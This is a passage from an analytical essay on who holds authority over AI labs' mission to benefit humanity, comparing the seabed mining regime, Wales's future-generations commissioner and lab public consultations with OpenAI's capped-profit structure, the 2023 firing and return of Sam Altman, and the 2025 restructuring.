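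A smaller Council of 36 countries supervises mining. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* contains the rules for filling its seats.

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 4 | Countries that consume or import a large share of the minerals |
| 4 | Countries chosen from the eight that have invested the most in seabed mining |
| 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land |
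| 6 | Developing countries with special interests, such as island and landlocked states |
| 18 | Countries from every region, to balance the Council geographically |

The Council tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, unless most members of any one "chamber" object. Each of the four-member groups is a chamber, and the developing countries in the last two groups together form another. Three of the four countries in the investors' group can therefore block a proposal that the other 33 countries support.

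Stopping a mine is harder still. A company's plan goes first to the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, whose members the Council elects. If the commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two thirds vote against it, including a majority in every chamber. If 34 countries vote against a mine and two members of the investors' chamber vote for it, that chamber splits two to two and the mine goes ahead. The recommendation also stands if the Council misses its deadline, which is normally 60 days. As in the bargaining example with delegates for release and delegates for waiting, the outcome depends on what happens if talks fail, and once the commission has backed a plan, the mine goes ahead if they do.

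These rules date from 1994, when governments revised the original terms to meet objections from developed countries. The revision also guarantees a consumer's seat to the country that had the largest economy when the convention came into force, if it joins and wants the seat. That country was the United States, which has never joined.

People other than diplomats have little formal say. Frank Murphy of French Polynesia, who has worked to get Indigenous rights into the draft mining rules, told Grist that "we have no vote" (*Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*). Officials had removed everything his group added to an earlier draft, and he thought it could happen again. *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026) reports that only 85 member states, about half the total, sent representatives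 to the Assembly in July 2026. Members and observers also complained that the Council had settled several decisions in closed meetings and adopted them in the session's last hour.

### What would each country receive?

The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) explains that mining companies would pay royalties to the Authority, which would have to share them fairly. The Authority has no royalties to share yet because nobody has begun commercial mining. *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* (Bombaka and Tippet, 2026) estimates, in 2018 dollars, how much countries would get each year if companies opened six mines by the early 2030s and the Authority used a formula from a 2025 report to its Finance Committee.

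| Recipient | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average African country | $344,000 | $1.8 million | $3.4 million |
| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $241,000 | $468,000 |
| Brazil | $2.3 million | $12.2 million | $23.6 million |

Bombaka and Tippet estimate that the average African country would receive 0.49% of the Authority's royalties. Total royalties in the last period would then be about $700 million a year, or roughly nine cents per person alive today. The mining companies would take 94% to 98% of gross revenue in the earlier periods, but they would also pay to build and run the mines, so their share of the profit would be smaller.

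The six mines are hypothetical, and Greenpeace, which wants a moratorium on seabed mining, commissioned the work. But Tsioumanis and colleagues report that some delegates also worried in July that it would be hard to design a sound way to share benefits if mining earned the Authority "little money". The Authority may also need to compensate countries whose own mines on land would lose income.

The Finance Committee has also worked on a proposal for a Common Heritage Fund, which would pay for research and training instead of, or as well as, sending cash to governments. This might do more good than giving each person a few cents. But Bombaka and Tippet object that the sums would be too small to leave the Authority a real choice, and that the plans don't guarantee developing countries a minimum payment.

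The convention also offers poorer countries a share in the mining itself. The Authority reserves some areas for developing countries and for the Enterprise, a mining business it is supposed to run on behalf of the international community. The 1994 revision ended governments' obligation to finance the Enterprise's first mine. More than thirty years later, the Enterprise still has no mine, though it does have an interim director-general.

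### Mining without the Authority's permission

The Authority has issued exploration contracts since 2001 but has not finished its rules for commercial mining. By the end of its July 2026 session, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause, while others wanted the rules quickly so that mining could begin. Naming humanity as the beneficiary did not settle the dispute, because countries that want a pause can point to ecosystems that scientists barely understand, and countries that want mining can point to metals and revenue.

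The United States has meanwhile opened its own route to seabed mining. It passed a law in 1980 as an interim measure while countries negotiated the convention, and kept it after deciding not to join. President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up applications in April 2025. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the law, began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit together. According to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day. It asked for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, including areas where two sister companies hold exploration contracts from the Authority.

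Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, quote NOAA's legal position that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which countries may exercise with reasonable regard for others. The Authority and the European Commission dispute this position. NOAA's spokeswoman described the aim as recovering minerals "for the benefit of the United States". In the main mining zone, the area companies have claimed through the American system is already about half the size of the area the international system has designated. According to Tsioumanis and colleagues, outside applications overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of the Enterprise's reserved areas.

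NOAA has already certified one exploration application from The Metals Company's subsidiary, which means it considers the firm capable and its plans sufficient. Conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026 because the agency had not shown the public the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on its combined application by mid-December. That decision would not yet allow mining, because it concerns certification. NOAA would then prepare an environmental impact statement and take more comments, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026).

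The Authority has struggled to respond. In January 2026 it wrote to 21 contractors asking whether anything might put them in breach of their duty to respect the international system. All of them replied that nothing would. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga, then asked an international tribunal to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July the tribunal's seabed chamber told the Authority to clarify the procedure behind the inquiry and both sides not to make the dispute worse. During the same session the Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract, although several members insisted that this did not clear the company. Members could not agree on whether to ask the tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the system. They also postponed a review of the Authority's performance again, and gave mining companies provisional observer status,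 according to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

The seabed treaty has partly worked. No company has yet mined the international seabed commercially, and nearly every country accepts that no one may claim it. But the International Seabed Authority has power only over those who joined or signed a contract with it. An AI body with the same design would have no power over a lab whose government stayed out, and few countries are home to a leading lab. It would also be harder to declare today's leading AI models common property, because private companies already own them, whereas governments declared the seabed's minerals common property before anyone had mined them.

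### A guardian for people not yet born

Future generations have no seat on the Authority's Council, although they will inherit the seabed. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a Future Generations Commissioner, who must act as a guardian of future people's ability to meet their needs. Future people cannot choose the commissioner, so the Welsh government appoints one for seven years. Sophie Howe was the first, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023.

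The commissioner advises Welsh public bodies, reviews how they take account of the long term, and makes recommendations. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation made after a review, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to reach its objectives. It must publish its response. The commissioner cannot veto decisions or fine anyone, and the powers to review and recommend do not cover private companies.

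Howe opposed a plan to spend more than £1 billion on a motorway relief road around Newport. A planning inspector supported the road, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019. He cited its cost and gave more weight than the inspector had to the environmental harm. Howe's objections may have influenced him, but he could lawfully have approved the road.

Courts have not made the Act much stronger. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let a challenge to a school closure in Neath Port Talbot proceed under it. She considered the relevant duty general and aspirational, and thought it covered a class of people rather than individuals. The public beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are in a similar position, because the 2025 agreements name them but give none of them a right to sue.

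### What the labs asked the public

AI labs have consulted living people, usually online and about how a chatbot should behave. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants to teams that would test democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow within the law. The programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, drew nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries. OpenAI chose the winning teams, which recruited their own participants. One team, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans which values ChatGPT should follow in hard conversations, such as one with a Christian girl considering an abortion. About nine in ten said the process had represented them well.

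OpenAI's January 2024 summary of the ten projects was more cautious, reporting that participants often changed their minds and that teams had trouble reaching people with limited access to digital technology. OpenAI had said at the start that the experiments were not meant to bind it. It set up a small team to continue the work.

Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on the answers. In 2023 it ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public participation in technology. They asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on each other's, and they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

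Anthropic and its partner turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had already written. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A small model trained on it did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise.

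The participants agreed on most statements but split into two groups. One wanted AI to put the common good above individual preferences, and the other wanted individual liberty to come first. The organisers kept statements that both groups supported, which is a reasonable way to write a common list but leaves out the disagreements a lab would most need help with.

OpenAI returned to the subject in August 2025 with what it called collective alignment. It asked over 1,000 people to rank several possible answers to contentious requests, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and declined others, and it had no obligation to make any. The exercise could lead to minor corrections to the Model Spec, but participants were judging answers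 to requests that OpenAI had selected.

The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys and discussions that began in 2024. About 1,000 people from some 60 or 70 countries take part in each round. They have answered questions about their hopes for AI, their fears and their personal relationships with chatbots. Participants have repeatedly said they trust the chatbots they use more than the companies that make them. The rounds include people from many more countries than Anthropic's American sample, but no lab has to act on the results.

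A random sample of 1,000 people would usually come within about three percentage points of how all eight billion would split on a yes-or-no question. Selection is a bigger problem than sample size, because an online panel leaves out everyone without internet access, however large it is. A global sample also includes few people from any small group. With 1,000 people from 65 countries, the average country has about 15 participants, and even a random group of 15 could be off by 25 points.

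In 2025, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission held hearings for about three months with charities and community groups, mainly in California. OpenAI chose the commission's convener, Daniel Zingale, and its advisers, who included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. OpenAI asked the commission how the nonprofit could do the most good, but not whether to restructure the company. The commission's July report called for a well-funded nonprofit that would involve communities in its work. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for charities. Larger grants from its restructured Foundation came later. The commission's advice did not bind the board, and people outside the United States had almost no part in the process.

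### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN has a wider membership than any lab. In August 2025 its General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their mandate does not cover military uses.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year it is to assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, without prescribing policy. The General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most of the leading labs are based, voted against it. The dialogue brings together governments and others to discuss AI governance. The resolution scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva and its second for 2027 in New York.

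Neither body can require a lab to do anything, including hand over information. The panel may still help directors who are trying to serve the mission. Those directors often disagree about risk, and an assessment by people no lab chose would be harder to dismiss as self-serving. But the panel's scientific expertise doesn't give it the authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

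### Coverage, selection, authority and power

The cases differ in whom they cover, how they choose participants, where their authority comes from, and what they can compel.

| Case | Coverage | Selection | Authority | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Seabed Authority | Members' populations, through governments | States send delegates; the Assembly elects the Council | Treaty | Over members and contractors only |
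| Welsh commissioner | Future people in Wales | Welsh government appoints | Statute | Public bodies must respond to certain recommendations |
| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Varied by project | OpenAI chose teams; teams recruited people | OpenAI's invitation | None |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Roughly representative sample | Anthropic's invitation | None |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | Over 1,000 people in several countries | OpenAI's recruitment | OpenAI's invitation | None |
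| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people a round, worldwide | Online recruitment | None over labs | None |
| Nonprofit Commission, 2025 | Mainly Californian charities and communities | OpenAI chose the commissioners | OpenAI's invitation | None |
| UN panel | Experts from many countries | General Assembly appoints | UN resolution | None |
| UN dialogue | UN member states and other participants | Governments send delegates | UN resolution | None |

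No entry in the table combines wide coverage with power over labs. The seabed arrangement comes closest, but the country most eager to mine has stayed outside it. The Welsh commissioner covers a small country but can make a decision-maker answer in public, which the labs' participants cannot do. No lab let participants decide whether to train or release its next model.

### Is limited consultation worth having?

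Limited consultation can improve decisions even when it isn't binding, because a lab's directors can't learn what people need by talking only to each other. Anthropic learned from its participants that it had given too little attention to disability, and it acted on what they said. OpenAI found passages in its Model Spec that people disliked. Each exercise cost very little compared with training a model. The published results also give outsiders evidence they can use against the lab later, since a company that has reported public opposition to a practice will find it harder to claim that nobody minds.

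The argument against consultation is that it lets a lab look accountable while keeping every decision. Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on urban policy, made this argument about city planning in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. She classed consultation as tokenism when citizens have no assurance that officials will act on their views. Suppose a lab asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should discuss religion and follows their answer. A year later, when legislators propose an outside regulator, the lab cites the exercise as proof that the public already guides its work. The participants never agreed to that use of their answers and cannot withdraw them.

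Consultation can also use up effort that might have gone into winning a vote. Murphy and other Indigenous advocates have spent years on a draft, and officials can still remove their words from it. They might reasonably prefer this to saying nothing, but their participation makes the process look more inclusive than its voting rules are.

Both arguments are sound, and they concern different uses of the same results. A survey can be good evidence of what people want without being their consent. A lab that treats it as evidence will ask about decisions it has not yet made and publish the answers it dislikes. It can also let participants add questions, as Anthropic's survey let them add rules. The lab would be wrong to present the answers as permission, especially on a subject the survey never raised.

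A lab could go further and adopt the Welsh rule. Before a major release, the OpenAI Foundation's board could put the decision to a panel that OpenAI had not chosen, and promise to follow the panel's recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. This would limit the board's freedom somewhat and delay the decision by a few weeks. The board would still be in control, because it could repeal its own rule.

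## How did the capped-profit structure test the duty?

The public has had no binding say in what OpenAI builds, so the company's promise to humanity has depended on the directors of its nonprofit. From 2019 to 2025, those directors controlled a business whose outside investors had agreed to limits on their profits. In November 2023, the directors used that control to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

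### Why OpenAI took investors

OpenAI's founders thought donations would pay for their research. By 2018 the board no longer believed this, mainly because of the cost of computing power. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 two years earlier. OpenAI also had to compete with for-profit companies for engineers. Donations had fallen far short of the billions that OpenAI (2019) expected to need in the years ahead.

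Whether OpenAI needed billions depends on how one reads its mission. The Charter assumes that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, questioned this in May 2026 while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk was an early funder of OpenAI and now owns a rival lab. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Campbell accepted that commercial AI products needed a lot of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

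Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers also played recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had fired him, to show that the company's leaders thought massive outside investment was necessary (The American Bazaar, 2026). A charity that did only safety research could have operated with far less money, but it would have had little control over what the leading labs released. Taking investors was a defensible way to pursue the mission, though not the only one.

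### A nonprofit above a business

In March 2019 OpenAI created a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board, and moved most of its staff there. OpenAI later replaced the partnership with a limited liability company and added other entities between it and the nonprofit, but the board kept control. The nonprofit handed over some of its assets in return for a capped stake, at a value that OpenAI says an independent valuation supported. It also kept the right to whatever was left once everyone else had reached their caps.

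OpenAI wrote in 2019 that the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter. This duty to a purpose departed from the usual rules for a business. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that by default the managers would have to put profit first, although courts would give them broad discretion.

OpenAI therefore had to warn people before they invested. The agreements that gave the Charter priority opened with a large purple box, and OpenAI told investors that it could reinvest all its cash and never pay them anything. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes the later company's operating agreement, which advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

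OpenAI also tried to keep investors' interests from influencing the board's decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any time, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. These rules were sensible in light of *Oberly*, but they covered only financial interests. By November 2023, three of the six directors worked for OpenAI and could want it to beat its competitors whether or not they owned shares.

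### Dividing a $10 million stake

Suppose an investor put $10 million into OpenAI's first round, where returns were capped at 100 times the investment. If the stake would be worth $5 billion without the cap, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $4 billion. The table also shows a cap of 6 times, an invented figure for a later investor.

| Value of the stake without a cap | Investor keeps, 100-times cap | Nonprofit gets, 100-times cap | Investor keeps, 6-times cap | Nonprofit gets, 6-times cap |
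|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 | $50 million | $0 |
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | $60 million | $440 million |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $60 million | $4.94 billion |

The nonprofit got nothing from a stake until it reached its cap. Until then, the investor gained from every extra dollar of profit, as an ordinary shareholder would. The cap determined who would own the proceeds of an enormous success, but it did little to change investors' incentives before then. Casey thought the cap would be easy to implement, but he said it was hard to decide what managers should do if reaching the maximum profit conflicted with the mission.

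The 100-times cap applied only to the first round, whose investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time. Microsoft invested a few months later and was not part of that round, according to Fortune (2019). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the 100-times cap to Microsoft's $13 billion and gets a limit of $1.3 trillion, which is probably much too high.

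OpenAI negotiated caps with each investor separately and expected them to fall as it made progress. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". It also cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. If those reports were right, a cap of 6 times the investment would reach about 37 times after ten years and pass 100 times after sixteen. A stake that was below its cap in 2025 and then grew by 20% a year or less would never reach it, so the nonprofit would receive nothing from that stake.

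The nonprofit's share also depended on how well its directors bargained. In 2023 Microsoft invested $10 billion and improved its financial stake. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value without adequately assessing what it received. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the facts.

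OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked which part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more money. He had a point, since a trustee who sells a child's house too cheaply may have breached her duty of care even if the child is still rich. But judging whether the nonprofit could have had more also requires an estimate of what its stake would have been worth without Microsoft's investment.

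### The power to declare AGI

OpenAI's licence to Microsoft covered only technology built before AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. This limit could have mattered more to humanity than the cap, because it concerned who controlled the most powerful systems as well as who profited from them.

The Charter's definition of AGI would have made it hard for the board to decide whether a model qualified. Suppose a model beat skilled people at 60% of the tasks in a broad test of paid work, but companies had handed over only 10% of those tasks to it. The board could reasonably say that the model outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, could reply that the test did not measure real work. Casey expected a "big dispute" if OpenAI was sincere about its mission.

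Declaring AGI would also have put the board at odds with Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power. It would not have given the public the technology, since OpenAI would have kept the system and its board would have decided who could use it. OpenAI had not declared AGI by October 2025, when it agreed to a new deal with Microsoft. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, an independent panel must now verify any declaration.

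### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive and took him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, off the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the three independent directors: McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from that month, OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove members, so the four could act without anyone else's approval.

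The board said in a statement published by OpenAI (2023) that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman resigned within hours. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, then replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. By then Altman was set to join Microsoft (The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023)).

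On Monday OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Their letter, which appears in full in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Nearly 500 people signed at first, and the total soon passed 700 out of about 770, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Sutskever, a director, also signed. Venture investors were exploring legal action, but the other directors were still willing to test whether the staff would quit (The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023)).

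The employees also had money at stake. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. After Altman returned, The Information reported that the sale would go ahead and that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and conceivably more. A $1 billion sale would have given employees about $1.3 million each on average. OpenAI told California's attorney general in 2025 that there was "zero support" for the claim that the employees had acted out of financial self-interest. The sale gave them a financial motive to sign the letter, but they could also have had other reasons, so it doesn't show how much the money mattered.

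The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not yet to the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined him, and Taylor became chair. Taylor (2023) wrote that he intended to step down once the transition was over, but he was still chair in May 2026. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. No investor gained a vote on the board, and the nonprofit kept its legal control over the business.

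### Agreed facts and disputed ones

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's removal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the report itself, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" and had given its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The day the summary came out, Altman rejoined the board, three new directors joined it, and OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

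WilmerHale criticised the directors for removing Altman quickly, without a full inquiry, advance warning to key people or a chance for him to respond. They had expected his removal to reduce the company's management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval.

Everyone accepts that trust had broken down and that the board had the power to act, but they disagree about whether Altman had deceived his directors. Toner testified that the dismissal was caused by a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, not by any single event (Fortune, 2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. Sutskever confirmed he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had collected evidence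 for about a year.

Murati, who had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)). The jury sided with OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)), but it was ruling on Musk's claims and did not decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

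The role of safety is also in dispute. WilmerHale found that the decision to dismiss Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", but it may still have involved safety. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. If he did, the directors could have had a complaint about his honesty that also concerned safety. They relied on their chief executive for much of what they knew about OpenAI's models, so they could hardly oversee safety if they could not believe him.

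### Control when the staff can leave

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* blames the outcome on what it calls "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with a large interest in a company's future profits. OpenAI had protected its board against shareholders, who might otherwise vote directors out or sue them. It had much less protection against its staff and Microsoft, whose skills and computers it could not replace. The chapter argues that these groups can pull a company away from its mission just as shareholders can.

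The board legally controlled the corporation, including its money and contracts, but it could not make 700 employees stay. Microsoft had the necessary computers and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, so if the employees had moved there, they could probably have built much the same systems with no profit cap and no nonprofit in control.

In their letter, the employees accused the directors of telling OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Closing a charity can be consistent with its mission. The trustees of a dangerous hospital, for example, might serve its patients best by closing it, but they would achieve little if all the doctors reopened it next door under an owner with fewer restrictions. Microsoft's offer therefore made a breakdown in talks much worse for the directors than for the staff.

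The chapter recommends that AI companies pay attention to everyone who holds equity, not only traditional shareholders. This would solve only part of the problem. Staff without shares can also resign together because they admire their boss or distrust the board, and an organisation that depends on a few hundred specialists would be vulnerable even without investors.

### A dismissal without evidence

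Another explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal so badly that nobody learned whether the structure could work. The employees complained that the board had never given them any written evidence, despite many requests. Although the board had Sutskever's memo, it gave the public only one sentence about candour. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* argued at the time that the board had "botched its role badly", but that the role still mattered because OpenAI's technology would affect most people far more than its market value would.

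A better-prepared board could have ordered an independent inquiry first and heard Altman's answers. It could then have briefed senior staff and Microsoft, and published its reasons on the day it acted. Giving notice would have been risky because Altman could have rallied support before the vote. McCauley testified that after the dismissal the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". But the directors lost the staff's support anyway, so they would have risked little by explaining more.

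An explanation may not have saved them. Sutskever wrote the memo and knew the evidence better than almost anyone, but he still signed the employees' letter. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Other employees might have read the memo, believed it and still signed for the same reason.

Bad handling therefore explains part of the directors' defeat, but the structure was also weak. A trustee can dismiss a child's investment adviser without first winning over the adviser's colleagues, whereas OpenAI's directors needed to win the support of hundreds of people with no formal vote within a few days.

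### Two sides with one mission

Both sides said they were serving the mission. The directors declared themselves "fully committed" to it when they fired Altman, and Toner later said they had aimed to make OpenAI better able to achieve it. The employees wrote that the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company". Both could have been sincere, because the mission does not specify whether humanity is better off with a leading lab run by a chief executive its directors distrust, or with a lab run by someone more trustworthy after its staff have left for Microsoft.

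Sutskever told the court in 2026 that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", as ABC7 News reported. This principle would justify directors giving up their authority if doing so served humanity better. It is reasonable for a charity, whose legal form is only a means to its purpose, but anyone who finds a safeguard inconvenient can use the same argument to justify removing it.

The directors would have had a stronger case if they had relied on their duty of care. Whatever they believed about AGI, they needed accurate information to oversee the company. Schizer testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive who fails to provide it, and that releasing a model without a required safety review would be unacceptable even if the model turned out to be safe. If the directors had defended the dismissal with three or four documented examples, the argument would have been about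 facts others could check.

WilmerHale found that the old directors were entitled to fire Altman but did not have to, which left the new directors free to bring him back. The duty to benefit humanity was therefore compatible with both firing him and reinstating him less than a week later.

### Investors set conditions

Investors in 2019 accepted OpenAI's terms, but investors in 2024 wanted them changed. In its response to the petition, OpenAI said that many potential investors had turned it down because it could not offer them traditional, easily understood equity. Those who did invest made their money conditional on changes to the structure.

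Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reports that investors in the autumn 2024 round required OpenAI to restructure within two years. Investors in a later round, led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, required it to do so by the end of 2025. Tens of billions of dollars depended on OpenAI meeting these deadlines.

OpenAI planned to meet its investors' conditions by turning the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a form that doesn't limit investors' returns. In practice, the funding therefore depended on removing the caps. Not For Private Gain had listed the caps among the safeguards at risk, and they disappeared in the 2025 restructuring. For a first-round stake capped at $1 billion but otherwise worth $5 billion, removing the cap would move $4 billion from the nonprofit to the investor, before counting anything the nonprofit received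 in exchange. OpenAI's original plan would also have made the business independent of the nonprofit's board.

The directors still had the legal power to keep the caps and risk losing the money, just as the old board could have kept Altman out and risked losing the staff. But OpenAI had argued since 2019 that it could not fulfil its mission without billions of dollars from investors, and directors who accepted that argument would have found it hard to justify turning the money down.

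## What did the 2025 restructuring keep, and how has it worked?

OpenAI's first plan for satisfying its investors, proposed in December 2024, went well beyond removing the caps. A PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder with no special powers and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. But under the deal OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit still appoints the directors of the business and can stop the release of a model, though it lost its claim to profits above the caps.

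### From the first plan to the final deal

OpenAI changed course on 5 May 2025, after former employees and campaigners had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. It announced that the nonprofit would stay in control but that the profit caps would go. Its agreements with the two attorneys general later in 2025 defined that control in 20 commitments. The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

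| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full management control | None beyond its shares | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The business | The business, subject to the controls above |
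| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The outcome is much better for the nonprofit than the December plan but worse than what it had before. Not For Private Gain accepts both points, calling the deal a substantial improvement on the original proposal but "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". It particularly criticises the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, but acknowledges that this right would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing.

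The attorneys general had to decide whether to object to a proposal, and they used their power to object to bargain for specific commitments. One argument for their choice is that such commitments are easier to police than a general duty to benefit humanity. An attorney general can check in a few minutes whether a director sits on one board or two. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. Not For Private Gain concedes that this could produce more oversight in practice than the old structure did, even though the nonprofit now controls less.

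### Class N stock

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from the ordinary shares that make up its 26% stake. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire stake and still control the board. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. When Fortune wrote in February 2026 that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control", it confused a share of the company's value with the power to choose its board.

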